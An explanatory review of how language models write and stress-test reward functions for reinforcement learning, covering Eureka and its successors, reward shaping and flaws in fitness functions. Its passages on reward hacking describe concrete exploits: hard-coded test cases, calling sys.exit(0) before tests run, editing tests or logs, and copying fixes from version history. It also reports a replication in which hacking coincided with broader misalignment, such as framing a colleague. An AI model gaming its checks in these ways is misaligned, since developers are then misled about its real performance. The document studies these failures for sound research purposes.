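# Language models that write and stress-test reward functions for reinforcement learning

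## Reward functions and how trained policies game them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system called the policy chooses what to do in each situation, receives a numerical score, and learns to score higher. A reward function, which is a rule or piece of code, calculates the score from what the policy did. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots in simulation. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it to make those models better at mathematics, programming and office work.

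The reward function largely determines what a policy learns, so a flawed one trains the wrong behaviour. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward functions and to test them for ways a policy could earn reward without doing the task.

### A robot hand and a coding agent

Most of the research uses one of two settings. In one, the policy controls a simulated robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. At each time step, the policy receives the positions of the fingers and the object and outputs motor commands, then a few lines of code compute a reward. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) includes an example of this code written by GPT-4. It gives up to 0.5 for matching the target orientation and up to 0.3 for keeping a fingertip close to the object, and subtracts up to 0.2 when the object spins too fast.

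In the other setting, the policy is a language model working as a coding agent. It gets a bug description and a workspace with a copy of the program's files and a command line, and it reads, edits and runs code until it declares the job finished. A test suite then feeds the program inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A reward function that checks finished work like this is called a verifier. When tests can't judge the work, as with an essay, another model may grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

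A rollout is the record of one attempt, from first action to last. The training environment consists of the task, the simulator or workspace, and the reward function. During training, the policy repeatedly produces a batch of rollouts, the reward function scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. The algorithm receives the scores but not the designer's reasons for choosing them.

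### The score as a stand-in

The designer of the coding task wants a program that works on every input a user might give it. The reward measures whether the program passed, say, twelve tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where x is the task, y is what the policy produced, r* is the value the designer would truly place on it, and r̃ is the reward that training uses. A reward function squeezes a great many different pieces of work into a few possible scores, so a correct program and a fraudulent one can both get a 1. Early in training this does little harm, because work that scores well is mostly good work. Long optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs for which nobody ever checked that score and value agree. This is Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target,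 it stops being a good measure.

In robot tasks, designers also deliberately make the reward differ from the true goal. The most faithful reward for the hand would be 1 when the object reaches its target and 0 otherwise. But an untrained hand moving at random almost never gets the object there, so nearly every rollout scores 0 and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add terms that guide the policy towards the goal, such as the fingertip term in GPT-4's code, and the result is called a shaped reward. They keep the plain measure of success as a separate fitness function, which they or an automated search use to compare candidate reward functions.

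A constructed example shows how shaping goes wrong. A robot arm has 200 time steps to put a peg in a hole. The reward function gives 1 point for every step on which the peg is within two centimetres of the hole, and 50 points for inserting it, which ends the rollout. Suppose the arm comes within range after step 40. If it inserts the peg ten steps later, it collects 10 points for nearness plus the 50-point bonus, or 60 in total. If it holds the peg above the hole until time runs out, it collects 160. Inserting the peg would earn more only if the bonus were above 150 points.

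Even that threshold depends on a setting outside the reward function. Most algorithms maximise a discounted sum,

G = Σ γᵗ rₜ

in which a point that arrives t steps from now counts for only γᵗ of a point, and the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Count from the moment the peg comes within range. At γ = 0.99, hovering is worth about 80 and finishing about 55, so the best policy hovers. At γ = 0.9, hovering is worth about 10 and finishing about 26, and the same reward function now teaches the task.

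Reward hacking is earning high reward without doing what the designer intended, and an exploit is one specific way of doing so, such as the arm's hovering. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the problem as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". Wang and colleagues cite a stricter definition from Skalse and colleagues, which covers only cases where optimising the imperfect reward worsens performance on the true one. Neither definition requires intent, and the arm hovers because hovering earns more reward.

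### Formula, check and workspace

A flaw can sit in the formula, in the check or in the workspace, and the repairs have little in common.

The formula is at fault when the reward function, computed exactly as written, rewards the wrong behavior. The hovering arm is one case. GPT-4's code for the hand, as Ma and colleagues print it, looks like another. The spin penalty starts once the object turns faster than 0.5, but the code scales it by exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which shrinks as the speed rises. The penalty is about 0.19 per step at a speed of 0.51 and about 0.001 at 1.5. A policy can therefore avoid most of the penalty by spinning the object faster, which is presumably the opposite of what a speed penalty is for.

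In other cases the designer has the right criterion but checks it weakly. For example, a task might ask for a function that returns the largest number in a list, but test it on only three lists. A program with three if-statements, one for each list, would pass every test but fail on other lists. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built an environment that deliberately allows this exploit and a cruder one, where the program calls sys.exit(0) to end normally before any test has checked its output. Adding tests would make the if-statement exploit harder but would not prevent the early exit.

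Even when the reward formula and the check are both sound, the environment can fail by leaving the answer where the policy can reach it. Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the workspace holds the project's full version history, including the later change in which the maintainers fixed the bug. The policy can copy that change and produce a correct program that passes the tests, but it has then practised looking up answers when the designer wanted it to practise debugging. A workspace can also let the policy edit the tests. Wang and colleagues sort exploits into four levels by what the policy takes advantage of, and they place test rewriting and log tampering at the environment level. The other three levels cover surface traits such as length and flattery, fabricated reasoning, and manipulation of the model that does the grading.

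### Reward design by trial and error

Before language models were used to write reward functions, people wrote them by hand and patched them when the policy misbehaved. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners at two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Fifteen had started from intuition and fifteen from somebody else's reward function (the answers overlap). Eighteen judged the result by watching the agent after training had finished, which means a flaw can go unnoticed for a full training run. Seven had seen the agent use a loophole and had changed the function to close it.

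Ma and colleagues also cite the survey as finding that 89% called their rewards sub-optimal, but that number does not match the survey's tallies. Four of the 24 respondents reported no suboptimal behaviour after training, so at most 83% could have seen any. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, and the exact percentage matters less than the experiment in the same paper.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a tiny grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step, and the goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the participants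 submitted numbers that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least some layouts the best policy under those numbers was not the one they wanted. Of the 30 submissions, 25 worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 also worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger. The participant therefore gave a reward of 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that participant's rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, which is the same kind of failure as the hovering arm, but with a reward written by a real expert. Booth and colleagues trace most of the failures to this habit of rating how good each state is to be in, when the algorithm adds up rewards over time. In their study, 83%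 of participants described rating states this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain success measure, but 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway.

A reward function can also encode the task correctly but work only with the settings its author happened to use. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the grid world and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the real task, once with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Agents trained on one of the reward functions did at least four times as well at 0.8 as at 0.99. So even a skilled reader may not be able to tell what a reward function will teach without training a policy on it or finding a good substitute for training.

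Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write and revise reward code for simulated robots, arguing that trial and error is much faster for a model that can write twenty versions of a function in a minute than for a person. Developers of language models also have to produce many verifiers, since every new training task needs its own. People whom the research organisation Epoch AI interviewed about training environments described increasing the number of tasks without losing quality as a major challenge, and consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a mark of quality. There is little reason to expect language models to be free of the habits that Booth and colleagues found, because the models learned to program largely from code that people wrote, presumably including people's reward functions.

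### When a hack spreads

There is evidence that language models that learn to cheat on tests can also misbehave in other settings. Jose and Stastny replicated, in an open environment, an experiment that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had reported in 2025. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that correct programs fail. The prompt contained hints about the exploits. In the runs that learned to hack, the hacking rate reached about 100%, and a score for misalignment (behaviour such as deception or sabotage that developers do not want) rose as the hacking began. The score did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. It averages ten measures, most of them from situations far from coding tests. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for a compliance violation to expand its own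 role. When Jose and Stastny added a line to the training prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable in this case, the policy still hacked, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of policies that never hacked.

That result comes from one model in one environment, which was built to be exploited, with hints supplied. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports a replication at the UK AI Security Institute with other open models. The hacking appeared consistently but the wider misalignment did not, and the reassuring line in the prompt had no measurable benefit. How reliably learning a hack leads to wider misalignment is therefore unsettled, but the possibility gives developers a reason to find exploits before training has reinforced them thousands of times.

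Language models could reduce reward gaming or make it worse. The relevant questions are how often trained policies still game the rewards that models write, and whether a model searching a training environment for flaws finds them sooner than a trained policy does. Most of the evidence is reported as the share of tasks that are hackable. A task counts as hackable once somebody has confirmed at least one exploit, so the share depends on who attacked the tasks and how hard they tried.

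## How a language model writes and refines reward code

The experiments by Booth and colleagues suggest that a designer often has to train a policy on a reward function to find out what behavior it produces. A system that writes reward functions automatically therefore needs a fast way to train policies on its drafts and a fixed measure for comparing the results. Ma and colleagues combined the two in 2023 in Eureka, which researchers still use as the baseline for new systems.

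### The reward design problem

Ma and colleagues adapt a definition that Singh, Lewis and Barto published in 2010. A reward design problem consists of a world model M, a space of reward functions 𝓡, a learning algorithm 𝒜 and a fitness function F. The world model lists the states that the robot and its surroundings can be in and the actions the robot can take, and it has a rule that gives the next state after each action. The learning algorithm takes a reward function R and returns 𝒜(R), a policy trained on R in that world. The fitness function takes a policy and returns one number for how well the policy does the task. The goal is to find

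R* = argmax F(𝒜(R)), over all R in 𝓡

or in words, the reward function whose trained policy scores highest on F.

This formula nests one optimisation inside another. The inner one is ordinary reinforcement learning, which raises R without access to F. The outer one chooses between reward functions using F. The designer can evaluate F only on a policy, so each evaluation requires a training run, and a low score doesn't show which line of R to change.

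The benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used come with fitness functions, most a line or two of code. For a four-legged "ant" robot, F is the distance it gains at each step. For a robot arm opening a cabinet, F is 1 if the drawer is more than 0.39 units open and 0 otherwise. For the robot hand, F counts consecutive successes, where success means bringing the object within 0.1 of its target rotation. Somebody has to supply F before the loop can start, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) calls this dependence Eureka's key limitation.

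### The Eureka loop

Eureka begins with the simulator's source code. A script cuts it down to the part that computes the robot's observations, which keeps the prompt short and hides the simulator's internals. GPT-4 receives this code, a short description of the task ("To make the ant run forward as fast as possible") and general formatting advice. It must return a Python function that uses only variables found in the environment code and outputs both the total reward and a list of its components, such as the rotation and fingertip terms for the robot hand.

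GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently from the same prompt. Eureka trains one policy on each function that runs without errors, using a standard algorithm, PPO. It trains them in Isaac Gym, which simulates thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor. Eureka then scores the policies with F and keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest.

Next, Eureka writes a text summary of how training went under that function. Ma and colleagues call this summary reward reflection. It lists the value of each reward component and of F at regular points during training, along with each one's maximum, mean and minimum. The prompt also gives GPT-4 rules for responding to these numbers. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component barely changes, the policy is failing to improve it, and GPT-4 should rescale it, rewrite it or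 drop it. If one component is much larger than the rest, GPT-4 should shrink it.

From F alone, GPT-4 would learn only that a function had scored, say, 3 out of 20. The summary might also show that the fingertip term reached its ceiling early while the rotation term stayed flat, which suggests where to edit. GPT-4 can't judge from the code alone whether a term works, because that also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings.

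GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions of the winning function. The changes can be small or structural. In Ma and colleagues' robot-hand example, one edit raises a constant to make the rotation term more sensitive, another adds the penalty on spin speed, and a third replaces the fingertip term. The original function added the raw distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so as printed it rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away. The new term shrinks as the distance grows.

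Each run has five of these iterations, and Eureka makes five independent runs per environment. At 16 candidates per iteration, that gives 400 reward functions per environment, or up to 11,600 across all 29. Within a run, GPT-4 receives only the best function from the previous iteration and its summary. Eureka returns the best function from the whole run, but if the third batch is worse than the second, the fourth still starts from the third.

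### What a batch of sixteen buys

Some of the functions that GPT-4 writes crash, for example because they use a variable that doesn't exist. But GPT-4 writes the 16 functions in a batch independently, so at least one is likely to run. If each had an 80% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash with probability 0.8¹⁶, or about 2.8%. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, the first batch had at least one function that ran.

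By this formula, a whole batch is still likely to fail when q is very close to 1. If the environment code is so confusing that 99% of drafts crash, every draft in the batch crashes 85% of the time. More samples from the same prompt would help only slowly, and a better prompt would help more.

Batches also make progress more likely once the code runs. If each draft has a 10% chance of improving on the current best, a batch of 16 has an 81% chance of containing an improvement.

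Picking the best of 16 candidates is unreliable, however, because Eureka trains only one policy per candidate and results vary with the random seed. The winner may owe its place partly to luck, and its score during the search tends to be too high. For the published results, Ma and colleagues train five new policies on each final reward function and average their scores. This removes most of the bias from the reported numbers, but it can't recover a better function that the search discarded after an unlucky run.

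### Results with GPT-4

Ma and colleagues ran Eureka with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks. Nine come with Isaac Gym and include balancing a pole on a cart, flying a quadcopter and making a humanoid run. The other 20 come from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark in which a pair of robot hands must do things like lift a pot or open a bottle. They compared Eureka's rewards with the benchmarks' own shaped rewards, written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

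Eureka's headline result is that its rewards outperformed the experts' on 83% of the tasks. That figure covers all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-hand tasks, but the paper says Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human rewards on these tasks, so the 83% presumably includes some ties.

The average gain was 52%. To average over tasks with different units, Ma and colleagues use a normalised score,

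(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where "sparse" is the score of a policy trained directly on F, and "human" is the score of a policy trained on the expert's reward. A score of 0 means the reward was no better than F itself, and 1 means it was as good as the expert's. A few tasks gave extremely high scores, so Ma and colleagues limited each task to the range from 0 to 3 before taking the average. This limit matters a great deal for the systems that came later.

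Ma and colleagues kept the learning algorithm's settings, which had been tuned to work well with the human rewards. This gave the human rewards an advantage, but Eureka had up to 400 attempts per task and used F to choose among them, while the expert's reward was a single function. The result shows that GPT-4 plus a large automated search beat the rewards that came with the benchmarks, but not that GPT-4 would beat an expert who had the same 400 training runs.

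GPT-4 probably didn't copy the expert rewards from its training data. Both benchmarks appeared around or after the model's knowledge cut-off in September 2021. On the Isaac tasks, Ma and colleagues also scored the same robot movements with Eureka's reward functions and the human-written ones. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and the correlation was even lower on harder tasks.

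On a selection of the two-hand tasks, Ma and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's first draft with the expert's reward function and let the loop improve it. The refined rewards beat both the expert's originals and those from ordinary Eureka on every task, even where the original was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter for a task but are worse at combining them into a reward, which fits what Booth and colleagues saw in their grid world.

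The Eureka researchers also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen. They first used Eureka to write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy on it, then continued training on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row. A policy trained directly on the spin couldn't complete one cycle, and neither could the first-stage policy without the extra training. The reward wasn't enough on its own, and a person had to break the task into stages.

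### What happens without each part of the loop

Two experiments by Ma and colleagues test whether the loop helps beyond generating a lot of code. In the first, GPT-4 wrote 32 first drafts, which take as many training runs as two iterations of 16. The best of the 32 did worse on both benchmarks than Eureka did after two iterations, so revising a tested function worked better than writing more first drafts for the same number of training runs.

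The second experiment removed the component values from the summary, so GPT-4 received only the changes in F during training. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops for robots with many joints, but the loop kept most of its benefit.

Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, but Eureka still matched or beat the human rewards on most of the Isaac tasks.

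### Templates, free code and feedback

Systems for writing rewards differ mainly in how much freedom the model has and what it learns about its earlier attempts.

Language to Rewards (L2R), also from 2023, gives the model the least freedom. One model describes the motion by filling in a template with sentences such as "object 1 should be close to object 2". A second model turns the description into calls to existing human-written reward functions and sets their parameters. The resulting code is unlikely to crash and the reward stays readable, but the model can't add a term that the template's author didn't think of.

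Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with their own version of L2R, which required them to write templates and reward functions for every environment. They based most of these on the components of the expert rewards, which gave L2R information that Eureka lacked. L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complicated ones. It was behind even after Eureka's first iteration, when both had tried the same number of functions. For the humanoid, L2R's reward consisted of three calls that set a target torso height of 1.1, a target speed of 3.6 and a target direction. It scored 0.0, no better than training on F alone.

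Ma and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. L2R's performance depends on how much work people put into the templates, and there is no obvious right amount. L2R was also designed for a different setting, in which a controller optimises the robot's actions against the reward.

Text2Reward, like Eureka, lets the model write free-form code. The model receives a plain-language goal and a compact description of the environment, and returns a shaped reward function in Python. According to a survey, *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025), a person can then describe how the policy fails, and the model revises the code. A person watching a robot can notice problems that a fitness function may miss, such as an awkward gait. But matching Eureka's search this way would require someone to watch 400 times per task.

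CARD also replaces human feedback with automated feedback. One model, the Coder, writes the reward, and an Evaluator analyses the policy's rollouts and suggests changes. According to *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), CARD's main saving comes from a quick check that screens reward functions before the compute-intensive training starts. Another system, ORSO, saves training runs by spreading a limited amount of training over several candidates and giving more to those that look promising.

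DrEureka, from 2024, helps transfer policies from simulators to real robots. A policy that has learned to walk on a simulated floor with one level of friction may fall over on a real floor with another. Engineers often handle this with domain randomisation, which varies quantities like friction and weight at random during training so that the policy learns to cope with the variation. Someone has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if they are too wide, it may never learn the task. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes DrEureka as an extension of Eureka that automates this choice as well.

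The reward for a real robot also has to account for safety. The ant's fitness function measures only forward progress, and a simulated motor can't burn out, so nothing in Eureka's standard loop penalises a gait that would wreck a machine. Ma and colleagues were able to get a safer gait for their humanoid by replacing the automatic summary with human comments, though the gait was slower. For hardware, a designer would have to put safety requirements into F or into the instructions to the model.

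### Successors in 2026

The newest systems keep Eureka's outline but change how the search keeps track of its history. The three strongest published this year all target a similar weakness in Eureka, which passes on only the best candidate from the latest batch and discards what worked before.

RF-Agent, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, stores every reward function in a tree, where each one grows out of the function it revises. To decide which function to develop next, it uses a formula from game-playing programs:

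UCT(child) = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ · (√(2 · log(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + σ(v))

The first term favours functions that scored well or led to others that did. The square root favours rarely visited branches, since N counts visits. The last term is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy, scaled to be comparable with other estimates. This estimate matters most on hard tasks, where nearly all early functions score zero on F and the first term doesn't distinguish them. The weight λ falls during the search, which therefore explores early and concentrates on the best branches later. For each new function, RF-Agent prompts the model for one of five kinds of revision, such as changing only the weights or combining the function with a strong one from another branch.

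MLREF, by Liu and colleagues, stores parts of reward functions as modules, each a named piece of code for one aspect of the task. Each reward is a weighted sum of modules. The weights come partly from the language model's judgement and partly from the correlation between a module's reward and the fitness score during training. The correlation is a rough guide, because a policy that is improving for other reasons can also raise a module's reward. If every new version scores well below the best so far, MLREF discards them all and returns to the previous set of modules.

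*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best functions found so far and gives the model three roles. As an Explorer, the model sees strong functions presented as conventional and must write something different. As a Guardian, it must carefully adjust the best function, and as an Evolver, it must combine two good ones. After a first batch without roles, each iteration produces 16 drafts. The mix shifts from 12 Explorer, 2 Guardian and 2 Evolver drafts to 8 Guardian and 8 Evolver drafts in the last iteration.

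In one of their examples, the task is to lift a pot with two hands. The first batch of reward functions scored zero. The Explorer then added a reward for moving the pot upwards while it was still well below the goal, with no limit on speed. The Guardian capped that speed at 1 and lowered the term's weight, and performance rose sharply. The Evolver combined the result with another function that gave a larger reward as the pot got higher.

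All three groups report large gains over Eureka when their methods and Eureka use the same language model and about 80 candidates per search. Their averages for the Isaac tasks use Ma and colleagues' normalised score without its limit of 3 per task. The table shows the published averages, then the averages recalculated with that limit applied to the printed scores for each task.

| System and source | Language model | Published average: Eureka → new system | With each task limited to 0–3 |
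|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent, Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 → 1.70 | 0.71 → 1.50 |
| RF-Agent, Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2.00 → 2.68 | 1.45 → 1.58 |
| MLREF, Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.14 → 3.29 | 1.83 → 1.76 |
| R2E, Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 1.46 → 2.49 | 1.44 → 1.64 |

Most of the difference comes from one task, opening the cabinet. The expert's reward scores only about 0.12 out of 1 on it, so a system that opens the cabinet every time gets a normalised score of about 8 in R2E's results. Nearly the same performance gets almost 14 in MLREF's results, which use slightly different baseline figures. This one task out of six or seven then largely determines the average. Solving it is a real improvement, but it isn't evidence that a system writes better rewards in general.

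With the limit in place, the gains over Eureka are small for the three stronger models, and MLREF falls slightly behind. Eureka, the 2023 method, also had the best average on eight of the 17 tasks that Liu and colleagues tested, compared with six for MLREF and three for RF-Agent. MLREF had the highest mean success rate on the ten two-hand tasks, at 0.708 against 0.664 for Eureka, but it ranked first on only two of them.

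The exception is GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model with which RF-Agent roughly doubles Eureka's score even under the limit. On three of the two-hand tasks, Eureka with that model did not reach half the human success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it. Careful search seems to help most when the model's drafts are poor.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the search. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o raised Eureka's limited score from 0.71 to 1.45. When Liu and colleagues replaced MLREF's DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the weaker GPT-4o on three tasks, performance dropped to 41% of the full system's. Removing the store of modules lowered it only to 73%. All three groups used older or cheaper models than the best available when they published, so any of these methods might well do better with a stronger model.

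Another reason for caution about the gains is that these comparisons on the Isaac tasks gave Eureka about 80 candidates, the size of one of its runs, whereas Ma and colleagues gave it five runs per environment and kept the best. The comparisons are fair at an equal search budget, but we learn little from them about how the successors would compare with Eureka at its original size. Cardenoso and Caarls also found that results vary so much between runs that the average candidate fails, and a designer needs several runs to find a good one.

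### What a search costs

The language model accounts for little of the cost of a reward search. Chang and colleagues report that a full R2E search of 80 candidates used between about 92,000 and 212,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. These tokens cost at most 0.74 yuan, or about ten US cents.

Training the policies takes nearly all of the time. On four consumer graphics cards (Nvidia RTX 4090s), the search took 48 minutes for the ant, or about 36 seconds per candidate. For one of the robot hands it took nearly 12 hours, or about nine minutes per candidate. Ma and colleagues used a machine with eight A100 cards, on which each Eureka run took less than a day, so the five runs for one environment could take up to five days. The search would take proportionally longer with a simulator slower than Isaac Gym or a task that needs longer training.

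Chang and colleagues also tested how the results change with the size of the search. They used three tasks: the ant, a robot hand and a pen whose cap two hands have to remove. First they varied the number of iterations with 16 candidates in each, and then they varied the batch size over five iterations:

| Candidates | Arrangement | Ant (speed) | Hand (successes) | Pen (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
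| 16 | 1 round of 16 | 4.83 | 16.6 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 5 rounds of 4 | 6.08 | 19.1 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 5 rounds of 8 | 6.57 | 20.9 | 0.75 |
| 48 | 3 rounds of 16 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 5 rounds of 16 | 7.26 | 23.4 | 0.90 |
| 112 | 7 rounds of 16 | 7.68 | 24.1 | 0.92 |
| 120 | 5 rounds of 24 | 7.98 | 24.4 | 0.95 |

Forty candidates over five rounds beat 48 over three on every task, although the difference on the hand task is within the noise. This supports the finding by Ma and colleagues that revising works better than writing more first drafts. The gains shrink as the budget grows, and increasing the number of candidates by half, from 80 to 120, raises each score by less than a tenth. The reported error margins seem to come from retraining with each final reward on five random seeds, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the search were repeated.

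None of the three new systems greatly reduces the computation each search needs. Gao and colleagues say that RF-Agent doesn't reduce the need for repeated training, and that reducing it is their next goal. Screening candidates before training, as CARD does, saves computation only if the quick check agrees with the result of full training, and a reward that looks sensible early on can still teach the wrong behaviour later. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* avoids reinforcement learning by having a coding model revise the robot's behaviour after a single trial. It describes this method as needing much less computation than Eureka but reaching lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from long training.

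## Whether policies exploit the reward code that models write

Eureka trains a policy on every working reward function that the language model writes, so a policy could exploit a loophole in any of them. The main protection is the fitness function F, which Eureka uses to rank the trained policies. A policy that exploits its reward usually scores poorly on F, and Eureka then drops that reward.

If a model had written the reward that led the robot arm to hover above the hole and collect points for nearness, and F were 1 when the peg goes in and 0 otherwise, the hovering policy would score 0. If another reward in the batch of 16 produced a policy that sometimes inserted the peg, the search would continue from that reward, and nobody would have to notice the hovering or work out what caused it.

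The policy doesn't train on F, so F is under far less optimization pressure than the reward code. But Eureka compares up to 400 policies per task on F and keeps the best. If the best policy happened to score well because of a flaw in F, the search still keeps its reward function. When every candidate scores zero, F also can't distinguish a reward function that the policy exploited from one that was merely useless.

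### What the fitness functions measure

People wrote the fitness functions for Eureka's benchmarks, and some measure much less than the task description asks for. In the kettle task, two robot hands have to hold a kettle and a bucket and pour water from one into the other. Ma and colleagues list the fitness function F as 1 if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't check whether any of the small balls that represent water leave the kettle. When Eureka refined the expert's reward for this task, the success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.91. The policy may well have poured the water, but holding the kettle level with its spout that close to the bucket would have scored just as well.

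Three of the four door tasks have descriptions that seem to contradict their names. For example, "DoorCloseInward" is described as opening a closed door. GPT-4 receives the description, but the search uses F to select reward functions, so if the two disagree, the search will favour whatever F measures.

Some versions of the loop also show F to the model. *RDA* (2026), which introduces the Reward Design Agent system, re-implements Eureka for comparison. The re-implementation's prompt gives the model the environment's success condition and asks for a large one-time reward when the policy meets it. The policy is then more likely to learn the right goal, but it also trains directly on any flaw in the success condition.

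### The robot hand's reward, line by line

The reward code for the robot hand shows what F can miss. Ma and colleagues print it as one listing that overlays GPT-4's edits on the original lines, with labels indicating which lines replaced which. The original appears to have had two terms, one for matching the target rotation and one for the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip.

The original distance term, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object, has no upper limit, while the rotation term can't exceed 1. A hand that threw the object more than one unit away would therefore receive more reward per step than a hand that held it in exactly the right orientation, unless the simulator ended the rollout. GPT-4's replacement, exp(−10 × distance), gives a reward of 0.61 at a distance of 0.05 and 0.05 at a distance of 0.30.

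Another of GPT-4's edits added the spin penalty that shrinks as the object turns faster. Above a speed v of 0.5, the penalty is

0.2 × exp(−5 × (v − 0.5))

The table compares this with a formula that grows with speed, 0.2 × (1 − exp(−5 × (v − 0.5))).

| Spin speed | Penalty as printed | Penalty that grows with speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.121 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.184 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.199 |

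A hand that turns the object through a given angle at a speed of 1.5 takes 40% as many steps as one turning it at 0.6, and its penalty on each step is about a ninetieth as large, so its total penalty is about 225 times smaller.

F is unlikely to reveal this mistake, since it counts how many target orientations the hand reaches in a row and doesn't measure how fast the object spins. A faster hand may reach more targets, so the faulty penalty could even raise F. Ma and colleagues don't report any policy that exploited either line. The flaws follow from the arithmetic of the printed code, which can't show how the trained hand behaved.

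A second example in the same paper also has the faulty penalty, with a threshold of 5 and no 0.2 multiplier. The penalty cancels the largest possible rotation reward just above the threshold, but almost disappears by a speed of 5.5. The F score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 when GPT-4 added this line. Perhaps the hand rarely spun that fast, so the line did nothing. The sudden penalty at the threshold could also have kept a policy that started out slower from crossing it, or the improvement could be luck.

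In another example from Ma and colleagues, each fingertip within 0.1 of the object earns exp(−10 × distance), but a fingertip farther away earns the full 1. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies if any fingertip is too far away. With the rotation term at 1, a hand with every fingertip 0.09 from the object earns 0.41 per step, while a hand with every fingertip out of range earns 0.5. The function still had a normalised score of 1.45, where the expert's reward scores 1, even though its values correlated negatively (−0.26) with the expert's. Ma and colleagues present such functions as evidence that Eureka can discover counterintuitive design principles. I'm more inclined to blame a coding slip for part of the negative correlation, though the high score is real either way.

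Shaping terms can also have a form that rules out this kind of loophole. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a designer can add a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) without changing which policy is best, where Φ is any score for how promising a state is, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. Suppose Φ is 1 when the peg is near the hole and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.99. Moving into range adds 0.99 to the reward, staying there subtracts 0.01 per step, and moving away subtracts 1, so the policy gains nothing by hovering. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that the model-written rewards in their experiments don't have to take this form, so they lack this guarantee. Eureka's prompts don't specify this form either.

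### Picking the luckiest candidate

Even a perfect F can mislead the search, because each score depends partly on random variation between training runs. Suppose all 16 reward functions in a batch are equally good, and their scores vary normally with standard deviation σ. The highest score will then be about 1.8σ above the true value on average. The figure rises to about 2.4σ for 80 candidates and 3σ for 400, so a larger search exaggerates the winner's quality more.

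Candidates usually differ in quality. If the real differences are as large as the noise, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real. If they are much larger than the noise, picking the candidate with the top score works well.

In a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, Wang, Tang and colleagues found that success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between reward functions written from the same prompt, but only 0.3 points between training runs on one function. In their simulated robot tasks, training noise and other unexplained variation were larger than the differences between reward functions, so a search for the best function would pick the wrong one more often.

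Cardenoso and Caarls found signs of the problem in their own system, LEARN-Opt. They used one fixed random seed throughout each search, then trained new policies with the winning rewards on that seed and on four new ones. The ant's average speed fell from 6.27 on the original seed to 5.30 on the new ones, and the cabinet score fell from 0.36 to 0.15. When they reran Eureka, they found no consistent drop, and scores were better on the new seeds in three of five tasks.

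Retraining on new seeds corrects the reported score for luck but not for a flaw in F, because the same F scores the new runs. If F overrates policies that flail forwards, it will overrate them again.

### When people watch the policies

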